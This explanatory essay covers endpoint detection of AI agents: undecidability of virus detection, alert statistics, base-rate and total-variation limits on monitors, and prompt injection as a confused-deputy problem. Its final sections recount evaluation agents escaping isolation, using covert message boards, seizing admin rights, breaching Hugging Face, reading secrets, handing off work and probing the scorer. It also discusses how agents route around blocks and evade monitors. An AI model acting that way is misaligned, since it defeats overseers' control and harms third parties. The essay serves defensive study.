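A scanner could try to work out what a file would do instead of looking for familiar bytes. Fred Cohen, whose work in the 1980s began the formal study of computer viruses, proved that no such scanner can be right about every program.

Cohen defines a virus as a program that infects other programs by modifying them to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. Suppose there were a procedure D that could examine any program, always finish, and correctly answer whether the program was a virus. Someone could then write a program CV that runs D on CV itself. If D answers "virus", CV infects nothing. If D answers "not a virus", CV infects another program. In short:

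CV is a virus if and only if D(CV) = "not a virus".

Either answer is wrong, so D cannot exist.

CV is an early example of a program whose actions depend on its detector, although its author wrote the check in advance. The impossibility result doesn't depend on this feature. Evans's *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* derives it from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can answer this correctly for every program. Evans takes an arbitrary program P, redirects its file changes to temporary copies so that P can't infect anything, and adds a virus at the end. The combined program infects a file only if P finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, and the proof doesn't require P to refer to a detector.

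Rice's theorem extends the impossibility to any non-trivial question about a program's behaviour. A review by Selcuk, Orhan and Batur lists problems that researchers have shown to be undecidable, meaning that no procedure can solve them in every case. One of these problems is detecting behaviour that appears only under certain triggers.

These proofs rule out a detector that always answers and is always right, but they allow one that is right almost all the time. As Evans points out, a detector can avoid all false positives by clearing every file, or avoid all misses by flagging every file, and vendors look for a tolerable compromise. The proofs also assume a computer with unlimited memory. In principle, one could find out whether a program halts on a real computer by running it until it finished or the machine returned to an earlier state. But a machine with only 16 kilobytes of memory has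 2^131,072 possible states, so this is useless in practice.

Cohen had reached a similar practical conclusion in 1984. A defender can build a scheme that detects any particular virus, but an attacker can build a virus to get past whatever scheme the defender uses. Cohen therefore suggested accepting some false alarms and misses to catch many viruses, which is roughly what antivirus vendors went on to do.

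Cohen also argues that detecting a virus by its behaviour runs into the same difficulty as judging a program from its text, and this argument applies more directly to agents. A virus acts as a surrogate for the user, and "the services used by a virus are legitimate in legitimate uses". For example, a compiler, which translates source code into a runnable program, meets Cohen's definition of a virus when it compiles a new version of itself, but only when someone gives it that particular source code. To decide whether a given use of the compiler will be viral, a detector has to judge the input, which is again the text of a program.

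An agent's harness is in much the same position. Its file can be legitimate, while the text it receives determines whether it does something harmful. The comparison has limits. Cohen's proof concerns precise detection of one formally defined behaviour, so it can't show how well an imperfect detector would do. Nobody has a comparably exact definition of harm for an accountant's agent, which makes the practical task harder.

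### Malware that calls a model

Some malware authors have also moved part of their programs' behaviour out of the file. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) reported the first malware the company had seen calling a language model while running. It listed five malware families with new AI features, and attackers had used three of them in real operations. Four of the five used a model, and the other carried text intended to get past AI-based security tools.

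One malware family, which a group backed by the Russian government used against Ukraine, queried a model for commands instead of storing them in its own code. Another used AI tools already installed on the victim's machine to help search for passwords and other secrets. The second case resembles the accountant's afternoon, because a scan of those tools would have found legitimate software. The malware that instructed them was a separate file, which a vendor could still identify.

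One experimental malware family was designed to have a language model rewrite its code. Google thinks this was probably an attempt to avoid signatures, and found that the malware could not yet compromise a device. Self-rewriting malware is older than language models. In 1984, Cohen sketched a virus that altered its text as it copied itself, and proved that no program can always tell whether two programs are versions of the same virus. A model may produce more varied versions, but the problem for signatures is the same.

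Later reports describe programs that leave more of the work to a model. The February edition of *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers malware that requested part of its code from Google's Gemini. Google judged the request "not malicious in its own right", since without the surrounding program it would look like an ordinary programming question. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group described Android malware that sent a model a description of the phone's screen and carried out the actions the model chose. This malware is structured essentially like an agent's harness, and its operators could supply the goal separately, so the same program could probably serve several purposes.

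Google's assessment of the threat has become more serious over the year. In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group had seen no revolutionary change from such experiments. By November 2026, it was reporting that attackers were increasingly moving from basic prompting to autonomous multi-agent systems. In the report's title, the group described this activity as having crossed "a significant threshold".

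Signatures remain useful against malware of this kind because the program that calls the model has fixed parts and no legitimate use. Once a vendor has found it, the vendor can block other copies without harming customers. Google says its Android protection automatically covers known versions of the malware it described in May, and it has also disabled accounts and other resources that attackers used to reach its models. A vendor can't block a popular coding agent in the same way, even after someone has misused it.

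### Identifying an agent

Canale and Soulis argue that, for legitimate agents, an organisation's question is whether the tool is authorised, which depends on the tool's identity and the organisation's policy. Their open-source detector contains signatures for 39 AI tools, based on evidence such as install paths, verified publishers and settings folders. It also has 184 entries for model services, mostly host names and address ranges.

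Commercial agents are easier to identify than home-made ones. On the test machine, Claude Code left all six kinds of evidence that the researchers looked for, including its program file, an editor extension, and its settings and history. A short home-made Python agent left only two, a connection to a model service and a shell. To find agents like this, the detector looks for a process that is connected to a listed service and has started a shell or another program that can run commands.

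The researchers compared this detector with three simpler ones on agents and three behavioural twins. One twin, for example, ran the same Python script as an agent but connected to a public index of Python packages. The AI components included a program that calls a model but has no tools. The table gives the majority result from five runs with ordinary user rights.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | AI components found (of 3) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
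|---|---|---|---|
| Program name only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Structural rule, selected types of program | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Structural rule, any program | 10 | 1 | 4 |
| Identity combined with behaviour | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Each structural rule raised four false alarms, one for each of the three twins and one for a routine software installation. The detector that used only program names missed all the synthetic agents because they ran inside general-purpose programs such as Python, but it recognised the commercial tools on the same computer.

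The perfect score in the last row overstates how well the detector would work in normal use, when it would scan once an hour. Most of the synthetic agents kept a connection and a shell open continuously, and the detector scanned them within seconds of their start. When the researchers ran an agent that worked intermittently and scanned it at random moments, the detector found it in 15 of 40 scans. Some model services also share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the detector has to rely on a record of recently used domain names that Windows keeps for only a short time. In a separate test of twelve long-lived connections to such services, it could identify none of them after five minutes.

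Canale and Soulis also corrected the detector after seeing earlier results, so some of the cases were no longer an independent test. Two agents appeared in only three of the five runs. With 12 agents on one workstation, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate is 74 to 100 per cent, which overlaps the intervals for the structural rules.

The researchers designed the detector mainly to detect unapproved agents that employees use in good faith, and they say an endpoint detector cannot win against a determined local administrator. The results therefore can't show how well it would identify an adaptive process trying to evade it.

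Even for cooperative agents, the catalogue needs regular updates. While writing their paper, the researchers found that an earlier version of the catalogue lacked one of Anthropic's published address ranges, and that a settings folder they had treated as evidence of one GitHub Copilot product was now used by another. They compare the upkeep to maintaining an antivirus signature base.

Within these limits, an organisation can use identification to find machines that have an unapproved agent, or machines to check after a vendor announces a flaw in its harness. But the detector never reads prompts, conversations or the contents of files, and its label "active" means only that a process belonging to the tool is running. On the test machine, the detector also gave that label to background services for Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex application, which run whether or not anyone is using them.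 A signature can therefore establish which agent is present, but not what it is doing. The accountant's agent could produce the same entry, with the same harness, user and model provider, when it adds up expenses in the morning and when it sends them to a stranger in the afternoon.

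## Can unusual behaviour still mark out harmful behaviour?

If a signature can't show what an agent is doing, a monitor has to use behavioural rules and baselines, which work as long as harmful activity looks different from ordinary activity. Forrest and colleagues could rely on that difference with sendmail, but an AI agent has no routine as narrow as sendmail's. The accountant's agent might add up expenses on Monday, then install a missing program and look up a saved password on Tuesday. Tuesday's work is new for this agent, and intruders also install programs and look up saved passwords.

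### Which rules agents set off

Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* reports one of the few public measurements, based on seven days of records from customers' Windows machines in June 2026. The security vendor's analysts looked at which behavioural rules AI coding agents and the programs they started had set off. They counted machines rather than events so that one busy machine could not dominate the result. Among the rules that block an action, credential access (attempts to reach stored passwords and similar secrets) made up 56.2 per cent and execution (running code in ways that attackers favour) 28.8 per cent.

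Sophos also has silent rules, which record an event without blocking it. The largest categories of hits on these rules were evasion (38.5 per cent) and command and control, or communication with an attacker's server (34.0 per cent). The labels describe what the rules were written to detect, so a hit under evasion doesn't mean that an agent was evading anything. Sophos attributes the hits to network calls, new processes and command lines that happen to resemble an attacker's.

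Of the credential rules, agents most often trigger the one that detects a program decrypting login data stored in a web browser. In Sophos's example, Claude Code needed the user's saved data to automate a browser through an add-on. Sophos considers this almost certainly harmless, but still thinks blocking it was right.

Some of the resemblance between agент behaviour and malicious behaviour is accidental. More than five years ago, Sophos wrote a rule to catch malicious scripts disguised with a particular style of text formatting. Agents now format some of their commands in a similar way, so Sophos has had to narrow the rule.

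In another case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official Python website. Sophos's product blocked the built-in Windows tool Codex chose. Over about ten minutes, Codex tried several variations with the same tool, then switched to a second built-in tool, which the product also blocked. Sophos says that changing methods after a block used to distinguish a live attacker from a simple script, and that harmless agents now do it routinely. The records don't show whether Codex inferred that a security product was stopping it or treated each block as an ordinary error.

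The study covers one week and one vendor's customers, and Sophos gives neither the number of machines that ran agents nor the number on which a rule fired. The percentages show which kinds of rule agents set off, but not how often, so 56.2 per cent could mean a few dozen machines or many thousands. Sophos says the shift in what normal activity looks like is "not large yet" and calls the data a first pass. It also could not establish the purpose of everything it found. For example, the coding tool Cursor tried to add a script to the Windows startup folder, and Sophos never saw what the script contained.

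### Few of the alerts are attacks

Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* covers incidents that had already reached the company's analysts, who monitor customers' machines. Between July 2025 and June 2026, the analysts tagged 86 cases for AI involvement. Sophos reviewed these and found that 34 were adversarial, 25 were harmless developer tools that had set off behavioural rules, and 27 mentioned AI only incidentally.

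Sophos then added four adversarial cases that analysts had found in other investigations, bringing the total to 38. In 30 of them, attackers had disguised malware as AI software, most often as Claude, so there was usually no working agent involved. Sophos found no confirmed case of an agent carrying out an attack with little human involvement. In two cases, a malicious software package had run on a customer's machine, and the analysts could not tell whether a person or an agent had installed it.

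Fishbein (2026), in *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, reviewed a much larger sample of about 16.9 million alerts for Intezer, a company that sells automated alert triage. About 73,000 of them, or 0.43 per cent, related to AI. In 94.1 per cent of these, legitimate activity had set off an older rule. Another 5.8 per cent were genuine risks without an attacker, such as an agent running with its permission checks turned off. Real attacks made up 0.02 per cent, or roughly 15 alerts, and none was a compromise caused by an organisation's own agent. Those Fishbein describes were phishing emails that used the names of AI companies as bait.

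AI-related alerts rose by 685 per cent, or nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. Fishbein applies this figure both to the number of these alerts and to their share of all alerts. Both can be right only if the total hardly changed. Fishbein also mentions an 18-fold rise in six months elsewhere. Intezer took on new customers during the period, which would increase the count even if agents behaved as before. The number rose every month, so alerts probably did increase, but the rate is uncertain.

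Both companies have a commercial interest in these findings. Sophos sells endpoint protection and analysts' time. Intezer's product closes alerts automatically, so the company benefits if customers believe that nearly all AI-related alerts are noise.

The 94.1 per cent also depends on someone having correctly decided which alerts were noise, and the available records can't always settle that. Elastic, another security vendor, reconstructed a Claude Code session on one customer's Mac on 23 July 2026. The session made a program on the laptop reachable from the internet, logged in to it through the public address, and installed components to keep the connection running. This could have been someone using an agent to look after a private dashboard, or something more serious. Even with several days of records, Elastic's analysts could not tell which, and they recommended writing down both readings.

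Cunningham and Feffer (2026), in *Context to Confidence*, call an attack technique ambiguous when its observable characteristics are not enough to determine intent. Much of what agents do is ambiguous in this sense. An analyst who marks alerts as noise because the activity looks like normal development will also mark a successful prompt injection as noise if it looks the same.

### Why a 1 per cent false positive rate is too high

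Intezer found only a tiny share of real attacks, and the study of security operations centres that Prinos and Brush cite found a similar share, so the result is not peculiar to AI. Much of the explanation is arithmetic that applies to any detector searching for something rare.

Suppose an organisation's computers run 10,000 sessions of work a day, one of which is harmful. A detector has a detection rate of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 1 per cent. On an average day it flags 0.9 harmful sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 harmless ones. If p is the share of sessions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, the share of alerts that are real is

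pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) = 0.9 / (0.9 + 99.99) ≈ 0.9 per cent.

Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, although the detector correctly classifies 99 per cent of harmless sessions and 90 per cent of harmful ones. Catching every harmful session would raise the share of real alerts to only about 1 per cent. Cutting the false positive rate by a factor of ten would raise it to about 8 per cent. For half the alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless session in 11,000.

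Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied this reasoning to a small installation that produced a million audit records a day and suffered two intrusions, each affecting ten records. One record in 50,000 therefore belonged to an intrusion. Even if a detector caught every intrusion record, it could flag only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. If it flagged 1 in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 per cent of its alarms would be real.

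Axelsson concluded that a detector's usefulness depends more on its false alarm rate than on its ability to recognise intrusions, because staff who see mostly false alarms learn to ignore the real ones. Research on operators of power stations and paper mills suggested that most people would lose faith in an alarm well before half its warnings were false. In the published test results Axelsson examined, the anomaly detectors of the time had false alarm rates several orders of magnitude too high, while some signature-based detectors came close to the required rate. Those detectors are long obsolete and Axelsson guessed the number of intrusions, but the calculation still holds for any organisation where attacks are rare.

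Agents make the problem worse if their harmless work sets off more rules than human work does. Suppose agents run 2,000 of the 10,000 daily sessions, and the detector flags 5 per cent of their harmless sessions instead of 1 per cent. It then raises 180 false alarms a day instead of 100, and the share of alerts that are real falls to 0.5 per cent. The 5 per cent is invented, because Sophos left out the totals needed to calculate a real rate.

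### The overlap between harmful and harmless sessions

A vendor can reduce false alarms by narrowing its rules, but the narrower rules will usually also miss more attacks. How good the compromise can be depends on how much harmful and harmless sessions overlap in the monitor's records. Statisticians measure this with the total variation distance. For any set S of possible records, compare the probability that a harmful session produces a record in S with the probability that a harmless session does. The distance is the largest difference that any choice of S can give:

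TV = max over S of |P_harmful(S) − P_harmless(S)|.

It is 0 if both kinds of session produce the same records equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same record.

A detector is in effect a choice of S, namely the records that make it raise an alarm. Its detection rate is P_harmful(S) and its false positive rate is P_harmless(S), so

detection rate − false positive rate ≤ TV.

Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, use this bound to explain why monitors of AI-written programs miss failures. The bound is a standard result, and *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) describes its use in detecting AI-written text.

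A small invented example shows what the distance means. Suppose a monitor puts every session into one of three categories.

| What the monitor records | Harmless sessions | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Work on local files only | 70% | 50% |
| A connection to a new address | 25% | 30% |
| Access to stored passwords | 5% | 20% |

The categories in the last two rows are more common among harmful sessions, by 5 and 15 percentage points, so the distance is 0.2. A detector that flags both categories catches 50 per cent of harmful sessions and flags 30 per cent of harmless ones. A detector that flags only access to passwords catches 20 per cent and flags 5 per cent. The gap between the two rates cannot exceed 20 points for any detector that uses these records.

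With a distance of 0.2, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 per cent can therefore catch at most 21 per cent of harmful sessions, and it may catch far fewer. In the example, the best way to reduce false positives to 1 per cent is to flag a random fifth of the sessions that access passwords, which would catch only 4 per cent of all harmful sessions. Even at 21 per cent, the organisation with one harmful session a day would miss it about four days in five and still have to deal with about 100 false alarms a day.

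A better algorithm can get closer to this limit, but it can't recover information that the observation doesn't contain, as Schnell (2026) explains for text detectors in *Who Wrote This?*. For a monitor that ignores which remote service a program uses, the distance between an agent and one of Canale and Soulis's behavioural twins is zero.

No one seems to have published a measurement of the distance between harmful and harmless agent sessions on working endpoints, so 0.2 is only an illustration. The distance would also differ between kinds of harm and change as agents and their uses changed.

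### How adaptation changes the distance

An adaptive process may be able to make its harmful behaviour look less unusual. There are often several ways to do a job on a computer. If the process expects a monitor to flag one of them, it can choose another that is common in harmless work, so that its records look more like those of harmless sessions.

Similarly, Schnell describes research in which paraphrasing machine-written text made it much harder to detect. The evidence for agents and EDR is much weaker. Codex's attempts to download Python show that an agent will change methods after a block, but its purpose was harmless and the product blocked the second tool too. Clearer examples of models acting to avoid detection come mostly from simulations, and they involve observers other than EDR.

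Trying alternatives can defeat a monitor even when an agent doesn't intend to avoid it. Feffer (2026), in *Beyond the Heatmap*, proposes that defenders count the distinct ways of carrying out an attack technique and check how many their rules detect. If the rules detected and blocked two ways out of eight, an agent that chose at random would be blocked on its first attempt a quarter of the time. If it kept trying other ways after each block, it would eventually reach one that no rule covered. Detection rules have always had gaps like this, but an agent that treats every block as a problem to solve will find them more often than a program that stops at the first error.

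Harmless work can also come to look more like an attack, and there is better evidence for this than for attacks coming to look harmless. The browser add-on that decrypts login data was helping its user, and each harmless session like that makes decrypting login data weaker evidence of theft. This can happen even if no agent knows about a monitor.

### Actions that an attacker can't avoid

Some harmful goals require a distinctive action, so a process pursuing them can't behave exactly like a harmless one. A process can't steal the passwords saved in a browser, for example, without reading them from somewhere. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research group at MITRE, uses the term "invariant behaviors" for observable actions that no version of an attack technique can avoid.

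Suppose every harmful session of a certain kind has to include action X, the sensor always records X, and a share b of harmless sessions also include it. The distance is then at least 1 − b. If b is 1 per cent, the distance is at least 0.99, and a rule that flags X catches every harmful session of that kind with a false positive rate of 1 per cent. Even a process that fully understands the monitor can't evade this rule, because avoiding X would mean giving up its goal.

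This protection depends on harmless programs seldom doing X. If agents became so common that 40 per cent of harmless sessions did X, the guaranteed distance would fall to 0.6 even if attackers behaved the same way. Feffer therefore scores a signal's robustness, which is how hard it is for an adversary to avoid, separately from its precision, which is how well it separates malicious from benign activity. A signal that attackers can't avoid can still be common in ordinary work, while the hash of one particular piece of malware is precise but easy to avoid.

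Other harmful goals require no distinctive action. When the accountant's agent sends totals.csv to a stranger, it performs the same steps as when it sends the file to the company's auditor. A monitor that records only the program, the file and that a connection was made has little information to tell the two apart.

### More telemetry, with some caution

The distance is always measured on what the monitor sees, so a defender can sometimes increase it by recording more. If the monitor also recorded who received totals.csv and could check the recipient against the organisation's known contacts, it could tell that the file went to a stranger. Schnell notes that the best possible detector can't get worse if the new observation includes everything in the old one. It may not improve, though, if the additional data doesn't distinguish the two cases.

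Watching for longer can help too. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) proves that as the number of independent samples from two different sources grows, the total variation distance between the collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of samples needed for reliable detection grows with the inverse square of the distance between single samples, so halving that distance quadruples the number. This result is less reassuring for endpoints than for text, because the steps in an agent's session depend on one another and a single step may do all the damage.

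Cao and colleagues measured how much better a monitor detects failures when it uses more of its records. They had AI agents write programs for tasks such as playing an arcade game or managing a simulated online service, along with checks meant to detect failures. The researchers then changed the environment so that some of the programs failed. In the game Seaquest, the programs' own checks missed 52 per cent of the failures. The researchers then added 32 randomly chosen checks on relationships in the data already recorded. These checks used evidence that the original ones hadn't, and the share of failures missed fell below 4 per cent.

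The same experiments show why a monitor can't simply flag everything unusual. Cao and colleagues built a general monitor that learned the normal range of each program's activity from 20 ordinary runs. It missed 5 per cent of the failures in Seaquest, 18 per cent in another game and none in the simulated service. When nothing had changed, it gave false alarms in at most 3 per cent of runs, so it would have looked excellent in a trial under stable conditions. But when the environment had changed and the program was still working, it raised an alarm in 52 to 69 per cent of cases. The monitor detected change well, but most of the changes it detected were harmless or at least survivable.

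A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the program's success count fell below half its usual level, missed 7 to 9 per cent of the failures in the three tasks. It flagged at most 11 per cent of the changed cases in which the program still worked. The researchers also asked an AI model to write a Seaquest monitor with broad coverage. That monitor missed no failures but raised an alarm in 99.75 per cent of normal runs.

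These programs failed by accident and could not reason about a monitor, so the figures don't predict how well EDR would catch a harmful agent. The figures still separate novelty from harm more clearly than field data can, because the researchers knew which programs had failed.

Collecting more data also costs money and creates noise. Cunningham and Feffer recommend looking for the smallest set of log sources that can distinguish malicious from benign use of a technique. They rank the sources partly by how much context they give about intent.

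### Rules for acts that are risky whoever performs them

An EDR product seldom has a success count to check, but it can look for acts that are dangerous regardless of who performs them or why. Sophos argues that vendors should adjust some rules to allow for known harmless agents but leave others alone, because the activity those rules catch is risky whether a person or an agent started it.

In one of Fishbein's examples, an agent needed a single access token and, to get it, copied every secret in a Mac's keychain, the system's password store, to a temporary file. There was no attacker, and the agent was doing its job, but all of the user's stored secrets were briefly exposed. An alert about this would be a false positive only if the rule's sole purpose was to find intruders.

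Using a rule to find risks as well as attacks also raises the base rate. In Intezer's data, about one in 5,000 AI-related alerts was a real attack, but about one in 17 was either an attack or a genuine risk. Most of the alerts are still noise, but analysts have much more reason to read them.

An adaptive agent that knows about a rule against decrypting browser passwords can avoid triggering it by leaving the passwords alone, which is what the defender wanted. The defender doesn't need to know whether the agent did so because it had inferred that it was being monitored. But if the rule detects only some of the ways to reach the passwords, the agent can use another, so the argument is strongest for rules that detect a step that every method requires.

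The main objection is false alarms. Canale and Soulis warn that when a detector responds with a notice the user has to acknowledge, each mistake interrupts someone who did nothing wrong, and a detector that interrupts every software build will lose its users' trust within a day. The Hacker News, a trade publication, suggests in its report on the Sophos study that security teams narrow the rules that fire on ordinary execution but keep the rules about credentials in force. The narrower rules could consider, for instance, which agent started the program or the reputation of a download's source.

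Exemptions for trusted agents are safest where the agents can do little harm. An exemption for the accountant's harness would also apply when the agent obeyed instructions in the supplier's invoice. Elastic therefore advises against closing an alert automatically just because Claude or Cursor appears in the chain of processes. It treats the ordinary programs that agents start as background information, but keeps the severity high when a session exposes secrets, opens a route in from the internet or installs something that will survive a restart. Its *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* rule specifically covers AI tools that open credential files, even though they sometimes have a legitimate reason to.

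A product can also block a dangerous act without asking an analyst to investigate it, as Sophos's did with the browser add-on. The user then loses some automation or has to arrange another way for the agent to log in. Blocking is probably acceptable for stored passwords, which few agents need to read in bulk. It would be much harder to accept for sending a file to a new address, which the accountant's agent may have to do several times a day.

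## What changes when no outside attacker is behind the process?

After a rule fires, an analyst has to work out who is responsible to decide what to do next. Suppose a process on the accountant's laptop has sent totals.csv to an unfamiliar address. If the process were ordinary software, the analyst would usually suspect someone outside the organisation.

The process may be malware whose author decided in advance what it should steal, in which case the analyst tries to find out where the file came from and whether other machines have a copy. Someone may instead be controlling the process remotely, which normally requires a connection to carry the commands. If the program is legitimate, an intruder may be using it through a stolen account, so the analyst checks when and from where the account's owner logged in. Depending on what the analyst finds, the security team removes the file, cuts the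 connection or resets the password.

The same reasoning helps the analyst dismiss false alarms. If the program is approved, the connection is expected and the accountant logged in as usual, there is probably no intruder. But an upload by an AI agent can be harmful even when all of this is true.

### Three explanations for one upload

Suppose the accountant's agent sent the file. An outsider may have steered it with a prompt injection in the supplier's invoice. The accountant may have told it to send the figures to a competitor. Or the accountant may have just asked it to have someone check the totals by five o'clock, and the agent uploaded the file to a public website that checks spreadsheets because it couldn't reach the company's auditor.

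The sensor's records could be the same each time, because the differences are mostly outside them.

| Explanation | Who wanted the file to leave | Where the evidence is | What remains after someone stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | An outsider | The invoice | The invoice, which the agent may read again |
| Harmful request | The accountant | The conversation with the agent | The accountant, who can ask again or send the file by hand |
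| Overstepping | Nobody | The task, and what the agent did when it couldn't reach the auditor | The same task and the same obstacle |

Prompt injection is a new form of a problem that Norm Hardy described in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Hardy's example was a compiler on a shared commercial computer. Users could name a file for the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also had permission to write to the system directory that held customers' billing records, because it kept its usage statistics there. A user who had no permission to write to the billing file named it as the output file, and the compiler used its own permission to overwrite the bills with debugging information.

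Nobody had altered the compiler or stolen a password. The compiler was a deputy, acting on behalf of others, with some authority from the user and some from the system's owners. It had no way to keep the two authorities separate when it opened a file.

The accountant's agent has a similar problem with the invoice. It has the accountant's permission to send files, and the invoice contains text from a stranger asking it to send one. The agent's problem is harder in one respect. The compiler could identify which part of its input was a file name, but a language model processes the accountant's request and the invoice as text in the same context, and it can't always distinguish which parts to follow.

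An outsider is involved in this case, but the analyst's usual checks won't find them because they have installed nothing, hold no password and have no connection for sending commands to the laptop. Their only trace in the telemetry may be the address that received the file.

The upload can happen without an outside attacker if the accountant asked for it. Users do ask agents for harmful things. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in areas including cyberattacks, surveillance and fraud. The accountant's employer would find the upload fairly familiar to investigate, because the agent has only replaced an email program. The main difficulty is that an EDR product without access to the prompt has no record of who proposed the upload.

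Overstepping is less familiar. Its closest equivalent in security is the insider threat, where someone with legitimate access does harm through malice or carelessness. Like an insider, the agent has a valid account and does mostly legitimate work. But investigators look for a malicious insider's motive, such as a grudge or debts, and for signs of secrecy. An agent that uploads a file to get it checked has no motive apart from the task, and it may openly report the upload as a success.

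An agent that evades its monitor with no outside attacker behind it resembles a conscientious employee who gets round a security rule to meet a deadline. The problem is larger with agents, because an organisation may run hundreds of copies of the same one, all of which encounter the same obstacle.

### OpenAI's alerts and Hugging Face's intruder

This happened on a large scale in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The models worked in an isolated environment that was supposed to keep them off the public internet. Many tried to cheat instead of solving the tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face because they thought it might hold material that would help.

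OpenAI had its first warning in May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with other agents through Artifactory, a service that supplied software packages to the test machines. The team also saw agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* includes this among the signs the company missed or failed to act on.

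On 27 June a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network ports to see which services respond. Responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the evaluation.

The responders had identified the right source. OpenAI doesn't say why staff let the run continue, but the evaluation was authorised and was meant to have models attack things, so a port sweep may not have seemed unusual. However, the authorisation covered the evaluation's tasks, which included neither the message board nor the route through the network. The day before the alert, agents had also given themselves administrator rights on Artifactory.

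OpenAI discovered those rights nine days later, after an outage. The agents had used Artifactory so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July, and a monitoring system raised an alert on 5 July. Responders then found an unauthorised account and other signs that someone had taken control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version.

This time the staff recognised a security incident, but they didn't understand its full extent. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication, although the responders on 27 June had already found it. OpenAI resumed its security evaluations on 7 July, and the next day agents were back on the internet.

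Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI's timeline lists no alert at the company between 5 and 19 July. Misinterpretation explains what happened after the earlier alerts, but OpenAI's sensors seem to have given staff nothing to interpret during the attack itself.

Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (16 July 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to sort security telemetry, and reports that a correlation between several signals revealed the compromise. Hugging Face then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events in hours instead of days. It had first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight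 model, on its own machines.

Hugging Face correctly concluded that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the entire intrusion. It also assumed, as most investigators would have, that an attacker was behind the agents. It did not know which model the attacker had used, but suggested that it was either a commercial model with its safeguards bypassed or an open-weight model without safeguards. It reported the incident to law enforcement.

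The assumption was partly right, because the agents were outsiders to Hugging Face, but nobody had decided to attack the company. OpenAI did not yet know that its models were involved either. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI's next alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, was for unusual requests to an identity service from accounts associated with Artifactory. Nothing yet linked it to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys.

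The investigation then led to an outside account where the agents had been storing files. On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, and its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside account. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly the next day. Axios reported that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

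Nearly all of what is known about detection inside OpenAI comes from OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a study of the incident by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, but the study's agreed scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and of OpenAI's own investigation. However, OpenAI has little reason to invent the missed warnings it reports, and it concedes that some could have led to an earlier response.

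The models also ran without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, including standing instructions to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the instructions and harness from those products reduced the models' tendency to attack systems outside the task by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. The incident therefore provides little evidence of how often a coding assistant in an ordinary office would do something similar. It is more informative about how defenders respond, since Hugging Face was protecting a working production system.

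Although there was no attacker with a motive, the agents' behaviour had a pattern that an investigator could have looked for. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's internal tests. These made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board. Someone investigating an insider might look for a grudge, but with these agents it would have been more useful to look for unsolved tasks and long reasoning allowances.

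### Does stopping the process end the threat?

When EDR isolates a machine or stops a process, responders usually expect the attacker to lose control and the danger to end. Malware often leaves something behind to restart it, so they look for that as well. OpenAI's experience suggests that with agents they may need to look for other things too.

On 5 July, OpenAI did more than stop a process. It took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. On 8 July, agents created a new message board on the rebuilt service. They were running on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the earlier board existed. OpenAI found that training had rewarded improvised communication between agents, and thinks this probably made it easier for the model to come up with the idea again. If so, part of the problem was in the model, and isolating a machine would not have removed it.

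On 19 July, in a separate evaluation run, a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. No running process connected the earlier agents to the later ones. The agents did not need to keep a program hidden on the service, because anyone who found the leftover material could get back in.

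Greenblatt reports that some agents also handed over work deliberately. The agent that started the July message board passed its work to another with the same task and a larger budget. Others ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the evaluation's automatic scorer worked. Stopping one of these agents early would have hindered the group very little, since roughly 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

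Human intruders also share stolen passwords and leave themselves ways back in, but an intruder still has to return to use them. In this case, OpenAI started each new run itself as part of its normal work. The same could happen on the accountant's laptop. If an analyst stops the harness and closes the alert, the agent may open the same invoice again on Monday.

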